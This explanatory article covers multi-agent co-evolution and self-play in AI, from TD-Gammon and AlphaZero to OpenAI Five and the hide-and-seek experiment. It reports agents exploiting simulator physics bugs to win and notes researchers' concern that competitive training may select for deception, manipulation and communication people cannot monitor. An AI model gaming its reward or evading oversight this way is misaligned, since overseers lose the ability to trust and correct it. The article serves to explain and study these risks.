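# Multi-agent co-evolution and competition as a route to AI capability, and its risks for safety

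## What does it mean for agents to improve each other?

Multi-agent co-evolution trains AI systems by having two or more learners adapt to each other, so that each one's progress changes the problem the others face. The best-known examples play games. TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, learned by playing against itself until it could compete with human experts, and AlphaZero later used the same method to surpass human players at chess, shogi and Go. Since 2024, researchers have applied the idea to large language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes setups in which two learners start from the same base model. A challenger poses problems at the edge of what a solver can do, and the solver learns from them, without any human-written tasks. The method works best where a program can check the answers.

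### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent is any program that chooses actions. It observes its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. An episode is one complete run, such as a game of chess in which the agent gets 0 after every move until the end, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. This total normally discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

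An agent learning alone in a maze has a fixed target because the maze's rules don't change. If it plays against another learner, a move that won last week may lose this week because the opponent has changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the main difficulties of training several agents at once, because the environment appears to shift for each agent and learning may never settle.

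In self-play, an agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself, which makes the difficulty more manageable and means the agent always has a well-matched opponent. Co-evolution is a broader term that includes self-play. It also covers learners with separate policies and different jobs, such as a pursuer and an evader, and an agent paired with a program that adjusts the agent's tasks as the agent improves.

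### Games and equilibria

How learners affect each other depends on how their rewards are related, which the field describes using terms from game theory. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, as when warehouse robots share the credit for every completed order. Most situations outside board games are mixed-motive, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first.

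The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example of a mixed-motive game. Two suspects, A and B, must each decide whether to confess or to lie, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the jail terms from Zhang and colleagues in years, with A's first and B's second.

| | B lies | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A lies** | 2, 2 | 8, 1 |
| **A confesses** | 1, 8 | 7, 7 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed set of opponents. If B lies, A serves two years by lying and one by confessing. If B confesses, A serves eight years by lying and seven by confessing. Confessing is therefore A's best response in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both confess, and neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. A set of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. Let πᵢ be player i's policy, π₋ᵢ everyone else's policies and uᵢ player i's payoff.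 The policies π* form a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ.

In the equilibrium here, each suspect serves seven years, when both could have served two. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, so two learners that each improve their own score can end up with an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

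Two-player zero-sum games are easier in this respect, because an equilibrium policy guarantees its player a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option at random a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. This is a large part of why researchers had their early successes in games like backgammon and Go, where finding the equilibrium is at least a sensible description of playing well.

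### The lone player on the Go board

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2019), makes the most influential argument that a second learner can make the first one more capable. It imagines someone alone at a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones. A player who learns by trial and error will eventually find it and then have nothing left to learn. But if a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way and lining the edge no longer works. The two are now playing Go, a game that has occupied people for millennia.

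Leibo and colleagues thought much AI research of the time was in the position of the lone player. Researchers had built rich simulated worlds and trained agents to run mazes, forage and pass memory tests, but each agent could become only as clever as its world required. To go further, researchers had to design more worlds, which was slow work, much like making video games. They call this the "problem problem", the engineering problem of producing enough interesting environments to learn from.

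Leibo and colleagues argue that life on Earth overcame this problem because every species is part of the environment of others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, filled the atmosphere with the oxygen that later organisms came to breathe. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to help an agent learn. Leibo and colleagues call the series an autocurriculum when it arises instead from agents adapting to each other.

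The mechanism has two layers, because a player must both choose a strategy (attack or defend, cooperate or defect) and learn to carry it out through long sequences of elementary moves. Suppose two strategies earn a player the same reward against its rival's current behavior, so it has no reason to prefer either. When the rival changes its behavior and one strategy starts to earn more, the player has a reason to learn the skills that strategy needs. Once the player has learned them, the rival's new behavior earns the rival less than before, so the rival shifts again. The paper calls each shift a challenge, meaning a change in how much one policy is worth compared with the alternatives.

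A reinforcement learning agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so designers usually make it experiment some of the time, which reduces its reward. In an autocurriculum, the agent can keep taking its highest-rated action and still meet new situations, because the other agents keep changing what that action leads to. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". It can also move an agent away from a mediocre solution that no small change would improve. In their example, an algorithm lets successful subpopulations of agents grow, and the resulting crowding makes their old behavior less rewarding. This leads the agents to escape poor solutions where single-agent methods had got stuck.

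This argument has limits. The paper's subtitle calls it a manifesto, and most of its support comes from biology, human history and a handful of game-playing systems. A changing opponent does not guarantee a useful lesson. In games with payoffs like those of rock-paper-scissors, players may go round in circles, relearning strategies they had dropped. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds that a new challenge need not be harder, and that adapting to it need not make an agent stronger in general. It also stresses that the environment limits what agents can learn. Rivalry in a pursuit-and-evasion game without tools will not produce tool use, and the agents in a well-known hide-and-seek experiment learned to use boxes and ramps that were already in their world. Similarly, adding a second player to the Go board greatly raises the ceiling on what an agent can learn, but both players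 still learn only Go.

Leibo and colleagues share some of these doubts. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will supply enough variety to solve the problem problem, since other animals also live among rivals but have not built up technology as people have. They suggest that humans escape the circles because culture preserves innovations for a long time, so that one can build on another.

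In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared results across many papers and found that co-evolution improved performance in most settings, but that the gains shrank as the systems approached a plateau. They attribute this partly to fixed environments, which limit the new experiences that agents can give each other. In much of the recent work they survey, the tasks, the scoring or the simulated world change along with the agents.

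### Challenges from rivals and from inside the group

Go is purely competitive, but Leibo and colleagues think cooperation can drive an autocurriculum too. They call a challenge exogenous if it comes from competitors at the same level, and endogenous if it comes from conflict or poor coordination among the parts of a single unit. A unit can be anything that learns or evolves, such as an animal, an ant colony, a company or a team of programs. An arms race between predator and prey is exogenous to both. Cancer is endogenous to the body, because cells that normally serve the body start to multiply in ways that harm it. The label depends on which unit is being considered, so a quarrel between two teammates is exogenous for each of them and endogenous for the team.

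Endogenous challenges often take the form of a social dilemma. The smallest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a larger one is a shared pasture. Each herder gains more from adding an animal than they lose from their share of the damage, so they all add animals until the grass is gone. One herder who holds back changes almost nothing. A remedy has to change the behaviour of many herders at once, usually through an institution, which is a set of rules or norms such as a penalty for overgrazing.

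But somebody has to enforce the penalty, and every herder would prefer that somebody else did. Solving the first dilemma has therefore created a second, and solving that may create a third. Leibo and colleagues see this regress as a sequence of ever larger problems that a group sets for itself. The evidence from machines is thin. Leibo and colleagues cite simulations in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much from a common stock, which they describe as "hints" of institutions, and they list the regress among the ideas that still need to be stated formally and tested experimentally.

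Both kinds of challenge can operate together. Ant colonies that have little internal conflict tend to beat colonies that have more, so competition between groups can favor cooperation within them.

### Three arrangements

People use the phrase "multi-agent AI" for at least three different things, and evidence about one is easily taken for evidence about another.

In co-training, agents learn from each other while their policies are still changing. Self-play is one example. Another, common in recent safety work, trains an attacker model to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and a defender model to refuse them. Zong and colleagues say that co-evolution requires at least two units to adapt, and each to keep reshaping the other's development, "rather than merely exchanging information or interacting."

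In a team of already trained models, by contrast, one instance of a model coordinates. It splits a job into parts and hands them to subagents, which are further instances that work on its instructions. The team may do what no single instance could do in the time available, but the job doesn't change any model's neural network.

Models that have finished training can also meet as rivals when different people deploy them to trade, bargain or compete for the same resource. These encounters matter for how the agents affect each other and bystanders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the possible failures by the agents' goals and by what people want from them. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, which is mostly a danger for teams. Agents with different goals may come into conflict. In a market, where customers depend on competition,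 agents may collude.

Distinguishing between these arrangements matters when interpreting results. If a hundred instances of a model finish a project quickly, that is evidence that dividing up work helps, but it is little evidence about whether competition during training builds ability. A trained model that deceives a trading partner may have learned to do so from human-written text, without ever training against an opponent.

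The boundaries are somewhat blurred. Zong and colleagues count a change in an agent's memory, tools or instructions as evolution, even when its neural network stays fixed, so a team that keeps and revises shared notes from one job to the next can qualify as co-evolving. Rivals in the marketplace also adapt, over a longer period, as developers and users copy the systems that do well and drop the ones that do badly. Hammond and colleagues treat this as a selection pressure separate from the one that training applies.

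Co-training interests both capability and safety researchers, largely because nobody has to specify in advance what the agents will learn. For capability researchers, it could provide a supply of problems that get harder as the agents improve. Hammond and colleagues note that several research groups have considered this kind of evolution-like training one of the more promising routes to highly general AI. Safety researchers worry that when one agent gains from another's loss, training may reward deception or aggression. Hammond and colleagues think training could plausibly select for such traits, as evolution seems to have done in humans. On one theory, human intelligence grew out of people's need to manipulate one another. Zong and colleagues add that agents that shape each other may develop attack strategies and ways of communicating that people cannot understand or easily monitor.

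## How did self-play produce superhuman game players?

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one of the earliest programs that learned from its own games. It played checkers on the IBM 701, which did not have enough memory to follow every line of play to its end, as IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* recounts. The program therefore looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features. Samuel chose the features, and the program learned how much each should count, and whether for or against a player, by playing against a stable copy of itself. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that 8 to 10 hours of machine play were enough for a program to become better at checkers than the person who wrote it. That was a modest standard, and the much stronger program he described in a 1967 follow-up, *Some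 Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, still could not outplay checkers masters.

### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, which used a neural network in place of Samuel's weighted sum. The network took a backgammon position as input and estimated how the game would end. The program used the same network to play both sides. On each turn, it scored the position that each legal move would lead to and chose the best move for the side to play.

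A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves and only the end reveals who won, so the program needed some way to tell which of its estimates along the way had been wrong. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a method that compares each estimate with the one that follows it. If the network rates White's chances at 60% and then, one move later, at 70%, the earlier figure was probably too low. After every move the program changed the network's weights w by this rule:

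w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed from k = 1 to t

Y(t) is the estimate at move t, and the first bracket is the gap between two successive estimates. The gradient ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate made at move k. The constant α keeps each step small. The constant λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. When λ is 0, the correction applies only to the latest estimate, and when λ is 1, it also applies in full to every earlier one. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1), so the estimates for earlier positions gradually come to reflect the true outcome.

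TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon network, started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features. Tesauro then gave the new network those same features, and it clearly surpassed Neurogammon. The famous versions of TD-Gammon combined self-play with a good deal of human knowledge about backgammon.

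TD-Gammon came very close to the best human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 had trained on 1.5 million games, and in 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the reigning world champion by 8 points. Forty games is a small sample in a dice game, so the program's effect on expert play is perhaps better evidence of its strength. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, some leading players tried it and won tournaments, and slotting virtually disappeared from competition.

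Tesauro thought self-play had worked in backgammon largely because of the dice. They forced the program into varied positions and helped bring even games played at random to an end. They also meant that a small change on the board usually made only a small change in the chance of winning. Without dice, a program that only plays itself may explore a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against its own play. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go, and Tesauro expected that programs would need an artificial source of randomness to learn such games.

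### The AlphaGo Zero loop

DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned Go partly by imitating human experts. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games.

A neural network with weights θ takes a board position s and gives two outputs, written (p, v) = f_θ(s). The vector p assigns a probability to each possible move. The number v predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

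The program does not simply play the network's favorite move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and stores what it finds in a branching tree. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Every simulation starts at the current position and steps down the tree, always taking the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c · P · √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

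Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is how many times the search has tried it. The constant c sets how much the search explores. U is high for an untried move to which the network gave a high probability, but it shrinks as the search tries the move more often, so in the long run the search favors moves that have led to good positions. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update Q for every move on the path.

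After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than the network's p because the search looks several moves ahead. The program picks a move from π, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. It then stores each position with its search probabilities π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.

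Training adjusts the network to predict both. For each stored position it reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The term −πᵀ log p is the cross-entropy, which measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is about 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly, so training shifts probability towards the second move.

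The term c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights times a constant c, which is 0.0001 here and is unrelated to the c in the search. The term discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Because its initial estimates are better, the same number of simulations finds stronger moves, which become the new training targets. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate.

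Silver and colleagues also supplied the randomness that Tesauro had thought necessary. They added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves the program chose moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each one. To keep the quality of the games high, a new version of the network had to win at least 55% of a 400-game match against the current best before it could replace it in generating games.

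### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied nearly the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues changed the loop to allow for draws, stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board and dropped the 55% test, so the latest network always generated the games. They trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the self-play games and 16 newer ones to train the network. The table gives the main matches for both programs.

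| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | won 61% of games |

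These opponents were already very strong. AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, and Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi. An earlier preprint by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gives an idea of how many games training took: 44 million for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for a shorter Go run. In the preprint's 100-game match, played at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the rest. The later match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The two programs ran on different hardware, which complicates the comparison, but AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It also examined only about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million.

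To compare self-play with learning from human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This second network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but within 24 hours of starting to train, AlphaGo Zero was beating the player that used it. Learning from its own games therefore took the program further than imitating human experts.

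Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time, the full system scored 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move it rated most probable without search, scored 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search also produced the move probabilities that the network was trained to match, so these experiments don't show what self-play would have achieved without search.

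### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2, a much messier game, and used no tree search during play. Two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in the other team's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts around 45 minutes, and the program makes about 20,000 decisions for each hero in that time, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network of about 159 million weights and used five copies of it to control the five heroes.

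Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At its peak, the system used 1,536 graphics processors to update the network and more than 170,000 processor cores to run the games. Each update used up to three million moments of play.

In 80% of the games the latest network played itself, and in the other 20% it played a past version. An agent trained only against its latest self can settle on a narrow set of strategies and forget how to handle other opponents, which Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. They therefore gave each past version i a quality score qᵢ and picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. When the current network beat a past version, that version's score fell by 0.01/(N · pᵢ), where N is the number of stored versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same.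 Versions that could still win therefore stayed in training, while those that always lost were picked less and less often. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from the same period, used a more elaborate pool of opponents.

A single win or loss after 20,000 decisions says little about which of them were good. The team therefore used a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate achievements that human players consider useful. A win was worth 5 points to every hero on the team, destroying a barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006 to the hero who collected it, while a hero lost 1 point for dying. Three adjustments kept these points roughly in line with winning:

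- The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, which made the game zero-sum. Without this, two copies could both score well by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.
- Heroes grow far more powerful as the game goes on, so late play would have produced most of the reward. The program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played.
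- Each hero received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. Over the course of training the team raised τ, which they called "team spirit", from 0.3 to 1. Early on, a hero could more easily learn from the results of its own actions, and later it had to play for the team.

In a small experiment where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but more slowly. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that later beat the world champions. A lead of 8.3 points means an 80% chance of winning, so the agent was still far weaker than that version, and it is unclear whether the simple reward would ever have produced an expert.

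The shaped reward was also a slightly imperfect measure of winning. While investigating a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's weights to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward.

In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. On April 13, 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether anyone could find a weakness. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), and its 42 losses were to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of its wins the human players had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

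The matches used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules, not the network, decided which items to buy. The network received all the visible information at once as numbers, while a human player has to click around the map to find it.

These restrictions limit how far the result applies to the full game, but a later experiment suggests that training had not reached its ceiling. The original ten-month run had included about twenty changes to the game, the network and the training setup. The team then trained a new agent from scratch using only the final setup. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the original.

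### What these games had in common

Tesauro later told IBM that games present researchers with "closed or trivial problems". Chess and Dota 2 are not trivial to play, but they are closed, because a computer can run the whole game and determine the result. All of these successes came in games with an exact simulator, a clear winner and two opposed sides, and computers could easily generate an enormous number of matches.

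An exact simulator lets a program practise in the same environment it will later face. OpenAI Five trained on the actual Dota 2 software, and the team could move the same agent to a newer version of the game eight days before the match with OG and continue training. AlphaZero also used the rules in its search, to work out the position after each move. Outside games, the simulator is often an approximation, and a policy may rely on something true only in the simulation. Tesauro pointed out in 1995 that a program learning to trade would have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from. He suggested starting with problems such as planning a robot's path, where a computer can simulate most of the environment. Looking ahead in a negotiation is harder still, because no set of rules determines what the other person will say next.

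In AlphaZero's training, success is defined by z, which records who won, so the search can make the network better at reaching good results only if those results are labelled correctly. Writing and giving advice have no rules that determine a winner, so someone has to supply a judge, and a program that trains against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The gap between OpenAI Five's shaped reward and its win rate is a mild example, in a game where the real result was still available as a check. The difficulty of judging results correctly is a large part of why language-model self-play has worked best on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

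When two sides compete in a zero-sum game, they cannot both do better by going easy on each other. An agent that trains against copies of itself therefore faces harder opponents as it improves. Silver and colleagues said their method applied most directly to zero-sum games in which both players can see everything. Berner and colleagues included games with hidden information, and proposed that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams if a computer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. Neither claim covers mixed-motive games. In those games, two copies of a policy can settle on a convention that works well between them but fails with anyone else, which is a problem in games like Diplomacy, where players must form alliances.

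The supply of games matters because the learning is so inefficient. At an hour a game, the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's shorter run would take a pair of human players more than 550 years without a break. Reusing data from the same games couldn't make up for a shortage in OpenAI Five's training. Early on, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. Experience is far slower and more expensive to produce in tasks that involve physical equipment or human participants, such as controlling a robot arm or negotiating a business deal.

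Self-play systems must repeat most of their training for each new task. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero a general learning method but notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, and each network began training with random moves.

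## Why can competition teach skills that nobody rewarded?

OpenAI Five learned to collect gold and destroy buildings because it earned points for both. In 2019 another group at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with a much simpler reward, which depended almost entirely on whether a seeker could see a hider. The hiders still learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb into them with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps out of reach. None of these skills earned points directly, but each helped one team beat what the other was doing at the time.

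### The hide-and-seek experiment

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) places one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place so that only the team that locked them can unlock them.

An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40%, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and neither team scores. After that, each hider gets +1 at every step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

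The agents trained by self-play, and went through six stages:

| Stage | New behavior | Total episodes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and climb in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 million |
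| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | After box surfing |

The scoring explains why each stage leads to the next. The preparation phase takes 96 steps, leaving 144 that are scored. If the hiders stay in a sealed shelter throughout, each hider gains 144 points (ignoring discounting) and each seeker loses 144. If a seeker uses the ramp to climb in with 50 steps to go and keeps the hiders in view, each hider scores 94 − 50 = 44 points and each seeker scores −44. Using the ramp therefore improves each seeker's score by 100 points. In stage 1 it would have made almost no difference, because the hiders were in the open and a seeker could run after them. The hiders' shelters made the ramp valuable, which is how an autocurriculum is supposed to work.

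Baker and colleagues expected stage 4 to be the last, but two more followed. Box surfing is possible because the simulator lets an agent push itself even when its feet are off the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. In its account of the experiment, OpenAI says that the agents found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported."

At least the early part of the sequence is repeatable. *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processor cores, used the same game as a test. It describes four stages, the first three being chasing, locked boxes and ramps, in that order.

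But the later stages depended on the scale of training, in particular on the size of the batch of recent experience used for each policy update. With batches of 32,000 or more, the agents needed about the same number of episodes to reach stage 4, and larger batches mainly saved time. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, they never reached it in the episodes allowed. Using a ramp takes a long run of correct moves, so small batches may have contained too few lucky successes to learn from, though this is a guess.

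The walls, team sizes and starting positions normally changed from game to game. When Baker and colleagues kept more of these the same, fewer of the six stages appeared. Presumably an agent that always plays in the same room can get by with a few habits that suit that room.

These agents also started out knowing nothing about the world, which helps explain why they needed so many games. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of web data. In a game with one hider and one seeker, these agents began using tools in similar ways much sooner. They already knew about objects, tools and geometry, and the web data probably included descriptions of forts, ramps and perhaps the 2019 experiment itself. The result suggests that prior knowledge can replace much of the trial and error. It is weaker evidence that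 competition can produce new ideas, since the models may have only had to recall them.

### Exploiting the simulator

Some of the agents' tricks relied on errors in the simulated physics. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes two that involved ramps. Hiders forced ramps out of the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

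Using a ramp cleverly and exploiting a bug both increase the reward, so training reinforces both. This is one reason safety researchers are wary of skills that nobody specified.

Karl Sims had run into the same problem in 1994, with creatures that evolved instead of learning. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes how he selected some for swimming, walking or jumping and others for competing over a green cube. Artificial genes determined each creature's body of jointed blocks and the network of sensors and simulated neurons that controlled it.

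In the cube contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If they finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the first creature's score was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

If one creature finished 1 unit away and its rival finished 3 units away, the first scored 1.5 and the rival scored 0.5. Typically, the best fifth of a population of 300 survived each generation and produced the offspring that replaced the rest.

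The creatures evolved different ways to win. Some pushed the rival away, some covered the cube with their bodies, and some batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. Batting and catching are better examples of unrewarded skills than pushing, because the score directly rewarded keeping the rival at a distance.

Each creature's score depended on its current rivals, which made improvement hard to measure. Sims tracked the best scores in each population, but he had to judge the overall results largely by eye. In some runs, the lead switched several times as new strategies appeared. In another, one population found a good strategy early and its rivals never found a way to counter it. Most creatures moved in much the same way whatever their opponent did.

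Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that gave them free energy, and his page links to video outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways. A single agent can exploit bugs too, but competition gives agents a reason to keep looking for them. Once the hiders had locked the ramps away, the seekers could no longer use them normally, and their best chance of winning was to exploit an odd feature of the simulator.

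The simulator also limits what competition can teach. Without movable ramps in the arena, stage 3 would never have happened, however long the two teams had played.

### Learning to stand before learning to wrestle

In hide-and-seek, even a clumsy seeker sometimes spots a hider, so the agents have something to learn from at the start. But in many contests, a beginner almost never wins by accident. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* when they trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in pairs.

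The four games were a race to opposite sides of the arena, a contest between a runner and a blocker, sumo wrestling, and penalty kicks. The reward, given only at the end of a game, was generally +1,000 for winning and −1,000 for losing. A humanoid that moves its joints at random falls over and has almost no chance of scoring a goal.

Bansal and colleagues therefore began by rewarding basic movement, such as standing up and walking forward. The reward at step t was

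r_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · R_t

Here s_t is the reward for basic movement, and R_t is the result of the contest, which is zero until the final step. The weight α fell steadily to zero, so the movement reward usually affected only the first 10–15% of training. After that, the agents trained only on the result, apart from small extra rewards such as a bonus for a goalkeeper who touched the ball.

The agents then learned skills that neither reward specified. A blocker raised its hand to stop the runner, and the runner learned to duck. One sumo wrestler charged, and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Penalty takers moved quickly left and right before kicking, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as a way of fooling the goalkeeper.

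To check whether the movement reward had produced these skills, the researchers trained other agents that received it throughout, along with the reward for winning. These agents clearly lost to the ones whose movement reward had faded out. The wrestlers mostly stood up and moved to the center of the ring, which the movement reward encouraged. The kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a good goalkeeper easily stopped them. Competition seems to have taught the more advanced skills, but the agents first needed the designers' movement reward to reach the point where they could learn from competing.

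Too much variety early in training could also prevent learning. The kickers never learned to kick when the ball and players started in widely varying positions, but with no variation they learned to kick from only one position. Bansal and colleagues solved this by starting with a little variation and gradually adding more. They also found that agents did worse when they always faced the latest version of their opponent than when they faced older versions too.

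### Curiosity as an alternative

Rewarding an agent for novelty, like giving it a rival, can get it to explore without rewarding particular skills. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with a novelty method in which an agent tracks how often it has been in each situation and earns more for reaching rare ones. In one version, a situation was defined only by the positions of the boxes, so the agent had a direct reason to move boxes to new places. In another, it included everything that a hide-and-seek agent could observe.

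Agents rewarded for novelty moved objects around without any obvious purpose. As more details counted towards novelty, they did less with the boxes and ramps, probably because they had many easier ways to reach a new situation. The agents that competed at hide-and-seek built shelters. OpenAI concluded that as simulated worlds became more complex, competition would be a better way than rewarding novelty to produce skills relevant to people.

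The comparison shows that a rival can direct exploration, but it is less clear that this makes competition better in general. People recognise a shelter as useful because they know what hiding is for, and the designers had chosen a game in which hiding wins. A curious agent might do better in a world where it is most useful to try everything once.

### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) said that the agents' strategies "could transfer to the real world." Baker and colleagues tested a more modest kind of transfer, to other tasks in the same simulator. They needed a test like this because the reward couldn't show whether the agents were still improving. If both teams improve at the same rate, their scores may not change.

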